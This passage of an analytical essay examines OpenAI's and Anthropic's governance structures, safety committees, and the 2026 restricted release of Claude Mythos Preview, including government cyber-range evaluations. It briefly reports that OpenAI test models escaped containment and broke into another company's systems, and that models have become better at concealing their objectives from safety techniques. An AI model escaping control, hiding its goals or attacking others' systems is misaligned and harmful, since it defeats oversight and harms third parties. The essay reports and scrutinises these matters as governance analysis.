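| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity therefore gave up most of an enormous fortune that it might never have received in exchange for a large one that it already has. That was a good trade if OpenAI was unlikely ever to earn enough to reach the caps on its investors' returns. But in 2019 Altman had defended the cap as a way to prevent one group of investors from capturing practically everything, and the new terms remove that protection in the case he was worried about.

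OpenAI partially compensated the Foundation with a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion.

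OpenAI presents the common stock as a way of "aligning long-term incentives". The stock does align them, which is a problem for a charity that is supposed to overrule the business. Under the cap, the nonprofit gained little from an ordinary commercial success. Now a profitable decision to keep a model's weights private, or to rush out a product, enriches the Foundation in the same proportion as Microsoft. The directors cannot keep the money for themselves, but they may well want it for medical research or for preparing society for AI, both causes the Foundation supports.

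### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object, subject to a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before the change, contains the fullest version of that list.

The Foundation now controls OpenAI Group through Class N shares, which only it holds. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and also let it remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or create other shares that can vote on directors. A 26% owner would normally have far less power. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, but it must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to any change that materially reduces their rights.

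On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. The Fletcher School at Tufts University explains that the board of such a corporation decides for itself how to weigh the public's interests.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security issues". If it says it is keeping a model's weights private to prevent misuse, the directors can consider only the mission, but if it calls the same decision product strategy, they can also consider profit. Second, a director could argue that profit serves the mission, because a richer OpenAI can do more safety research and stay ahead of less careful rivals. OpenAI describes the mission and commercial success as advancing together.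 A director who believes that could follow the rule and still choose the more profitable option every time.

The strongest practical power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's published standards. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board. He can attend its meetings, however, and the company must give him the information its directors get.

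Delaware also required that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, have no seat on the company's board. California asked, in slightly different wording, that one "current" director besides Kolter serve only the Foundation.

The SSC can impose a restriction that costs OpenAI money, and if it does, outsiders have good reason to believe that the concern behind it is sincere. But nothing in the memorandum lets the committee, or anyone else outside the company's management and board, order OpenAI to lift a restriction that makes money. If OpenAI exaggerated the danger of publishing a model's weights to keep selling access, the SSC's power to halt releases would not help. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but that would be a drastic response to an overcautious release policy.

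Critics disagreed about how much the conditions would achieve. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, had wanted the company to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation, as Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, did when it became a for-profit business in the 1990s. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the deal, LAist reported. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, still considered it contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

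Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement, which now reads only that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Earlier tax filings had referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Dropping "safely" is a bad sign about OpenAI's priorities, but the complaint seems overstated. The memorandum preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and its separate rule on safety and security binds the directors more tightly than the word in the tax filings did.

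### What Musk v. Altman decided

While the attorneys general were negotiating, Musk was asking a court to rule that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. He first sued in February 2024, almost five years after OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. His central claims were that OpenAI's leaders had misused his contributions to a charity (breach of charitable trust) and had profited from them unfairly (unjust enrichment). He accused Microsoft of helping them.

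On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The finding did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) and other news reports correctly described the result as the rejection of a $150 billion claim. But the verdict did not decide whether anyone had betrayed OpenAI's mission, because a time limit bars old claims whether or not they are true. The court therefore neither vindicated the restructuring nor ruled on the embarrassing documents from the trial. Even a successful appeal on the time limit would leave the question of betrayal undecided.

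The attorneys general did not answer the question either. They agreed not to object to a new structure, and according to the memorandum, California relied on information from OpenAI when it made that decision. The trial is useful to outsiders mainly for the documents and sworn testimony it produced, which include the best evidence so far of what the SSC does.

### Two delays

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information before its final review, and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back.

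Kolter's testimony is the clearest evidence that nonprofit control has affected OpenAI's business, because he was under oath and delaying a launch usually hurts the company. It also supports the idea that a small, routine power can succeed where dismissing a chief executive failed, since employees don't threaten to resign over a postponed launch.

Kolter's account does not establish how much the two delays cost OpenAI, because it leaves unclear whether they lasted days or months and whether the company was otherwise ready to launch. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse. The two delays do not include OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which came four months after Kolter testified.

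The SSC's power faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into another company's computer systems. Not For Private Gain (2026) argued in September that the nonprofit had kept control over exactly this kind of safety matter, but that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the SSC had heard about earlier containment failures or had any part in the decisions that followed. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site relaying TechCrunch's reporting, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a question about his view of its approach to safety.

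The critics' most practical complaint is about staff. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had not appointed a chief executive. If the committee lacks staff, however, the Foundation can demand them, because the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide, free of charge, the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

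Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the arrangement differently at the trial, calling the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, and they can reasonably work at the company, where the models are. But the committee that can stop a release belongs to the nonprofit, and it can hardly check the company's research if it depends on the company to interpret it.

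Not For Private Gain went through 20 of OpenAI's commitments one by one. It rated OpenAI compliant with five, presumed compliance with eight more and thought three potentially broken:

| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N shares; the SSC's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's contractual right of approval; training for directors |
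| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 | Protecting teenagers; board committees of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit |
| Too early to judge | 2 | The second nonprofit-only director; the annual public report |

The group opposed the restructuring from the start and had every reason to look for breaches, yet it did not identify one with certainty. It could not confirm much compliance either, and had to presume compliance with eight commitments because so little about them is public. For example, OpenAI has not published the SSC's contract with the company or the agreement on resources, and without the agreement the group could not settle one of the three possible breaches. Keeping these documents secret does not protect any dangerous technology. Publishing them would do OpenAI little harm and would let outsiders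 see what the committee can do.

### Nine directors on both boards

At the time of that report, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced a second such director, Paul Christiano, who also joined the SSC. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. After leaving in 2021, he founded a nonprofit to study the problem and later advised the American government on testing advanced models.

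Christiano's appointment satisfied Delaware's version of the condition seven weeks before the deadline. Whether it satisfied California's is less clear. If "current" in that version meant someone already on the board in October 2025, an existing director should have given up a company seat. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a hostile assessment of the restructuring's first year, accepted that Christiano met the requirement but called this the "bare minimum" and suggested that the appointment was a public-relations move after the July incident.

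That suspicion is hard to reconcile with what Christiano (2026) wrote that day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He said that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a more reassuring director. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence on the committee is encouraging, but the committee's published decisions would be better evidence.

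The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, still sit on both boards. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and the business moving together. The argument has some merit, since two hostile boards could repeat the chaos of 2023, and a Foundation director who also attends the company's meetings will know more about what the company is doing. But the same people must represent the charity when its interests differ from the company's. The attorneys general addressed this with annual training for the directors on their separate duties, whose teachers include the company's own chief compliance officer.

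When OpenAI reorganised the SSC in September 2024, its members besides Kolter were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All three now sit on both boards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CalMatters after the 2025 deal that the committee needed more independence, and hoped for a body without a "pull toward profits".

Some directors have business ties as well. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract, about two months after the deal with California, with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run a bank and a financial services company that OpenAI features as customers on its website.

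None of this shows that a director made a bad decision for money, but these are conflicts of interest by Thompson's definition. Most of them give directors more reason to overlook dangers than to invent them, because a chip supplier profits when OpenAI sells more AI and a customer wants the newest models promptly. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who counts as independent.

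California can still enforce its conditions in court, and the *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the attorney general's office has opened an investigation into the July incident. The memorandum also requires the company to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission. OpenAI had not published the first report by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked the company to include in it when and why the SSC had used its powers.

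A stock market listing will probably be the next strain on nonprofit control. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering an initial public offering in 2027. Public shareholders could not vote out the Foundation's appointees as long as the Class N terms survive the offering, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will. A share price would still show every employee each day what a delay costs them, and employees did more than any voting shareholder to reverse the board's decision in 2023.

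## Does Anthropic's ownership structure make its warnings more credible?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering, together with a private sale to seven technology companies, had raised about $119.5 billion before fees. Shareholders want the share price to rise, and they may be disappointed if the company holds back a model for safety. Anthropic tries to counter this pressure with a trust that has no financial stake in the company and chooses most of its directors. The trust could make the company's warnings more believable, provided the directors it chooses can insist on caution even when that costs money.

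### A company founded by people who left OpenAI

Most of Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. They had seen OpenAI attach a business to a charity and chose a simpler structure. Anthropic is a single company with no charity above it (PitchBook, 2026).

Anthropic states on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, that Delaware law requires it, as a public benefit corporation (PBC), to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. The stated purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that people are better off in the long run.

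Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have room to refuse a profit. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who uses Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his bid would have breached their duty to shareholders because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation. A PBC's directors could have weighed the harm to the public against the price.

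Anthropic's directors could also have taken the money. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and Delaware lets only shareholders, not people whom a dangerous model might harm, sue over how directors balance that benefit against profit. The state does require a periodic statement on how the company has served the people it affects, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic's disclosures for describing effort instead of results. OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule that bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues.

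### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) because PBC status leaves so much to the directors' judgment. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explained that it would gain the power to elect a majority of the board over time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the final prospectus, that the LTBT now elects four of the seven directors, under rights it has held since February.

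The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued the prospectus. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

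In the S-1, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. General good judgment may be enough for picking directors, but it is less useful for working out whether a particular model is dangerous. Trustees without technical knowledge would have to get much of it from the company's own staff.

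Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot stop a release itself. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it exerts influence through its advice and its choice of directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over releases, and its chair has testified to two delays. No comparable test of the LTBT is publicly known.

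Seven of the founders hold the other large block of power through a company they own, whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic set out these terms in October and kept them in the final prospectus in November. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not one of the company's owners, though Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

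| Class of share | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public; the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

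The LTBT's four-to-three board majority is thin. On 7 October, the online post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed the trust's directors as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with the fourth seat vacant. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the other three seats. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split along those lines, even though the trust nominally controlled the majority. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats now carries an additional approval requirement.

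### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, the threat to the LTBT came from investors. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a law professor's paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. The professor thought Anthropic's structure was better, but noted that a supermajority of its investors could end the arrangement. loops found no such power in the charter. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any power to dismantle the LTBT without that consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

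Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The employees' Class E shares would fit that arrangement, since they have no financial value and carry votes on only a few matters. If both accounts are right, Anthropic has moved the power to override the trust from outside investors to insiders.

That is an improvement if the main danger is investors who want faster growth. It looks less reassuring given that OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, founders who fell out with the LTBT could lawfully do something similar with their employees' help. Many employees own shares and would have money at stake in the vote. But many also joined because they worry about AI, and they might well side with the trustees against a founder who had become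 careless.

The founders' special share keeps 50.1% of the general vote even as founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that it disappears only after the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining members decides how to vote the share, and if they cannot agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Four must agree while all seven are in the group, but if only three remained, any two who agreed, possibly the two Amodeis, would control most of the general vote.

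Once the founders' share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect its three directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will keep its four seats because its own share doesn't expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The founders' majority would no longer protect the company from outside shareholders, who would win general votes for the first time.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

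Safety is partly a selling point, because businesses that give Claude their code and confidential documents have reason to prefer a supplier they trust. Anthropic presents its unusual structure on the cover of the S-1 as an expression of its commitment to safety. Nolan reports that the company also lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business.

The same commitment has brought Anthropic into conflict with the American government. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory. In September a divided appeals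 court upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

Anthropic also warned investors that its models could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It said they do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. It disclosed that the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". It doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

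These disclosures give Anthropic reasons both for and against talking about danger. The company gains by sounding careful, because a reputation for care can bring in corporate customers. But the Pentagon dispute shows that acting carefully can be expensive, and an investor who took the warnings about catastrophe literally might not buy the shares. That may be why Mowshowitz found Anthropic playing down its own willingness to pay for safety.

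### Why a prospectus is different from a speech

An executive who exaggerates in a speech mostly risks embarrassment, but false statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company can owe damages to buyers who lose money if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates an important fact or omits one needed to keep the document from being misleading. This applies even if the mistake was honest. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they checked with reasonable care.

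Liability therefore makes reassuring statements more believable, but it does much less for warnings. Investors could have sued Anthropic if it had told them that it could reliably detect a deceptive model while knowing that it could not. Shareholders who lose money can complain that a company hid a danger, but hardly that it warned them too much, so lawyers have a strong reason to include every risk they can think of. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic spent about 30% of its 240,000 words on risks.

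Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. After that, Anthropic could hardly leave the subject out of the prospectus without appearing to conceal it, even if every other executive privately disagreed with him. The sentence about "existential risks" is therefore almost worthless as evidence of what the company believes.

Anthropic's admission about measuring its models' behaviour is better evidence because it is specific, it embarrasses a company that markets itself on safety, and outsiders can compare it with the tests that Anthropic and others publish. It does not establish how likely a catastrophe is, or that keeping a model's weights private would prevent one.

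Speeches also carry legal risk. Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If Claude contributed to a disaster, the victims' lawyers would quote years of such statements to show that the company knew what could happen. A public warning could therefore cost Anthropic money, though the amount is hard to estimate. Chakravorti's larger complaint is that Anthropic counts these harms only as costs to itself. A prospectus is meant to tell buyers about their own risks, so his criticism is really of the law. He proposes a second document about the risks to everyone else.

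### The case that the structure helps

Outside shareholders can do very little to hurry Anthropic. The company tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. According to Zinner, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% after the listing. Neither can vote on general matters. An ordinary company with such large and commercially interested shareholders would probably have to give them more say.

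Unlike the founders, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so neither a delay nor a decision to sell more widely would cost them money. Adding people without a stake is the kind of remedy Thompson recommends for a conflict of interest.

Each founder has also pledged to donate 80% of their roughly 240 million Class A shares, which are worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price of $83. A founder who kept the pledge would be left with about $4 billion at that price. If a three-month delay cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, but only about $200 million of that would come from the shares they meant to keep.

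The company has done more than make a promise. Lichtenberg reports that it put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, those shares were worth about $70 billion.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that "the real test" would come when the public benefit became costly. The Pentagon dispute was arguably such a test, and Anthropic held to its position despite the cost. But this was in February, months before the listing, and there is no public evidence that the LTBT made the decision. The episode is therefore better evidence about the people who run Anthropic than about its ownership structure.

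### The case that it does not

Until the founders hand over the shares they have pledged, they can delay or change their minds. Even a founder who fully intends to give has an unselfish reason to want a higher share price, because it would make the gift larger. This applies, for example, to someone who hopes to spend $16 billion on curing diseases. The Public Benefit Fund has the same conflict of interest, because it also becomes richer when Anthropic does.

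Lichtenberg points out that the special share would let the founders keep majority control even if they donated 98% of their stock. This protects their judgment from investors, but it also means that no shareholder could outvote them if they became overconfident or persuaded themselves that humanity needs Anthropic to win. Only the LTBT's directors could stop them, and the founders may be able to overrule the LTBT if employees agree.

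*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), published in Fortune, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release "survives a missed revenue target". Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 level would total about $67 billion, which would not cover that year's commitments even before Anthropic paid any staff.

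The share sale eased the financial pressure on Anthropic for now. The company expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, and by Mowshowitz's October count it already had $131 billion on hand. It could therefore survive several bad quarters, including a delay of a few months. But at its present revenue it would need more than 13 years of sales to cover the whole $900 billion. Its directors have therefore committed it to rapid growth without shareholders forcing them to.

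Suppliers have some influence over Anthropic even without votes. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend money towards the rent for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares in November. Contracts set the milestones Anthropic must meet to draw some of its financing and what happens if it cannot pay, though Zinner found no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to pressure it. PitchBook identifies a sharper dependence on xAI, a direct competitor that rents computing to Anthropic under a contract either side can end with 90 days' notice. An emergency move could cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

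On balance, Anthropic's ownership structure, like OpenAI's, adds credibility to warnings that cost the company sales, but much less to warnings that bring in money. When Anthropic limits a model such as Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers, or when Amodei asks for laws on frontier models, the trustees have no particular duty to check whether the company has exaggerated the danger.

### Do other companies' structures predict their positions?

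Among the largest American developers, whether a company has a body to protect its mission does not reliably predict whether it favours controls on access.

| Developer | Owner | Who can stop a release for safety | Position on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public and private shareholders; founders hold 50.1% of the general vote | Management and the board; the LTBT elects most directors | Keeps Claude's weights private |
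| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | Management, or a committee of the Foundation's board | Sells its strongest models; published two smaller ones in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Management, under Alphabet's board | Sells Gemini; publishes its smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares | Management, under Meta's board | Published Llama 4's weights |
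| xAI | SpaceX | Management, under SpaceX's board | Sells Grok; has published some older versions |

Google has no equivalent of the LTBT and still keeps its strongest models closed. Founder control does not predict much about openness either. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* compares Anthropic's plan with Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, but Meta published Llama 4, while Anthropic has kept every version of Claude closed. How each company makes money may explain more. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away costs it less than it would cost Anthropic, which sells access.

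Five companies are too few to show whether trusts and foundations make companies cautious. Suppose exactly one of the five favours open weights, and ownership structure has no effect on which one. Three of the five have no separate body to protect a mission, so there is a 60% chance that the company favouring open weights is one of those three. That result would look like evidence that structure matters, even though it arose by chance.

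The companies are not independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and took many of its beliefs with them, and people who already fear AI are more likely to set up a trust. Even if every company with such a body restricted access to its models, the founders' beliefs could explain both choices.

OpenAI's history is a better comparison, because its policy changed within a single company. As a capped-profit company, it published the full GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed a year later, and published two open-weight models in August 2025, after DeepSeek had embarrassed it. The nonprofit controlled the business throughout. Competition and the need for revenue seem to have affected OpenAI's position on access more than its legal form did.

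## Were the restricted model releases of 2026 about danger or business?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic had built it as a general-purpose model, but its skill with software also made it unusually good at finding security flaws and writing programs that exploit them. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that only the most skilled human researchers could do better. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about.

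Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain important software. Its eleven outside partners at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records a later expansion to about 150 more. Participants paid $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6 according to LLM Stats. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

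LLM Stats also reports that Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction. The company used its own discretion, which makes a conflict of interest more serious by Dennis Thompson's criteria.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

Many people thought the announcement was marketing. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, saw "reason for cynicism, given Anthropic's history", but added that in the story of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf did come in the end.

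A shortage of computing power could also explain the restriction, since it would produce the same high price and short customer list. Two months later Anthropic sold a model of the same class to the public at $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the launch. Anthropic may have found more computing power by then, or it may have needed the two months to build safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which without Anthropic's capacity figures for April.

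The $100 million in free usage doesn't rule out a shortage, because it equals only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Mythos Preview was about as expensive to run as the June model, and the June price at least covered Anthropic's costs, the credits cost the company no more than $40 million.

A short list of vetted customers also has the benefit of making it harder for rivals to distil the model, but Anthropic gave access to Google, which sells the competing Gemini models. Google is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud business, as do Amazon and Microsoft. These companies run much of the world's software, so they belonged on any list of defenders, but they were also the customers Anthropic had most reason to please.

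### Could cheaper models do the same?

Within two days of the announcement, the security company AISLE tried to reproduce Anthropic's showcase results with small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the code that contained each flaw, added some context and had the models assess it. All eight models found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. One small open model explained it fully and another came close, but a third classified the code as sound.

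A reader then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where it had been fixed. AISLE ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. They caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the original but raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Repaired code is a harder test than ordinary code because it still looks suspicious. Even so, a tool that raised false alarms this often would overwhelm the people who check its reports.

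The experiment also did not test whether the models could search large bodies of code for the flaws, as Mythos Preview had done, because AISLE gave them the relevant passage. Fort acknowledged that the tests did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaws by themselves. The Decoder was less careful and headlined its report *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. An online post, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, complains that people often cited the study for far more than it had claimed.

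AISLE sells a product that competes with Anthropic's, and its pitch is that the surrounding system matters more than the model. But it published its transcripts, so others can check them, and its point about cost is serious. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* points out that a model that needs ten attempts may still be worth using if each attempt costs a tenth as much. Mythos Preview's input price was about 227 times that of the cheapest model AISLE tested. This price comparison leaves out the time people waste on false alarms.

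In a later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counted three published FreeBSD flaws credited to Anthropic and three to AISLE. The counts are small, and AISLE's system can use several developers' models, so the tie is weak evidence of what small open models can do alone. It does suggest that a determined team could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview.

### Was the danger real?

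Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a wide 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had called the two models equal based on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

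Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on finding flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the results they received from the model. Their lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI still concluded that the danger was more than hype, because wide access to such a model would force everyone to fix flaws much faster.

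The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over, in 32 steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). The model completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, and was the first to finish. Shah (2026) reported a retest in May in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In December, the institute published results on a much harder network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*.

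| Test in 2026 | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| April, small network | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May, same network | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May, second network | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December, hardened network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

None of these networks had active defenders. In April the institute said only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. For the December tests, the institute switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than it had intended. But the institute had hardened that network and had not deliberately planted a way to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from the summer, never succeeded.

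In November, OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra, a model with much greater underlying hacking ability than the one Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April. Safeguards may have improved enough to justify this, or competition may have made both companies more willing to take the risk. The institute's December results don't show which explanation is right, because they measure what the model can do without its safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can get from it.

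More evidence of Mythos Preview's abilities came from an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, had effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys using 60 hours of work and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

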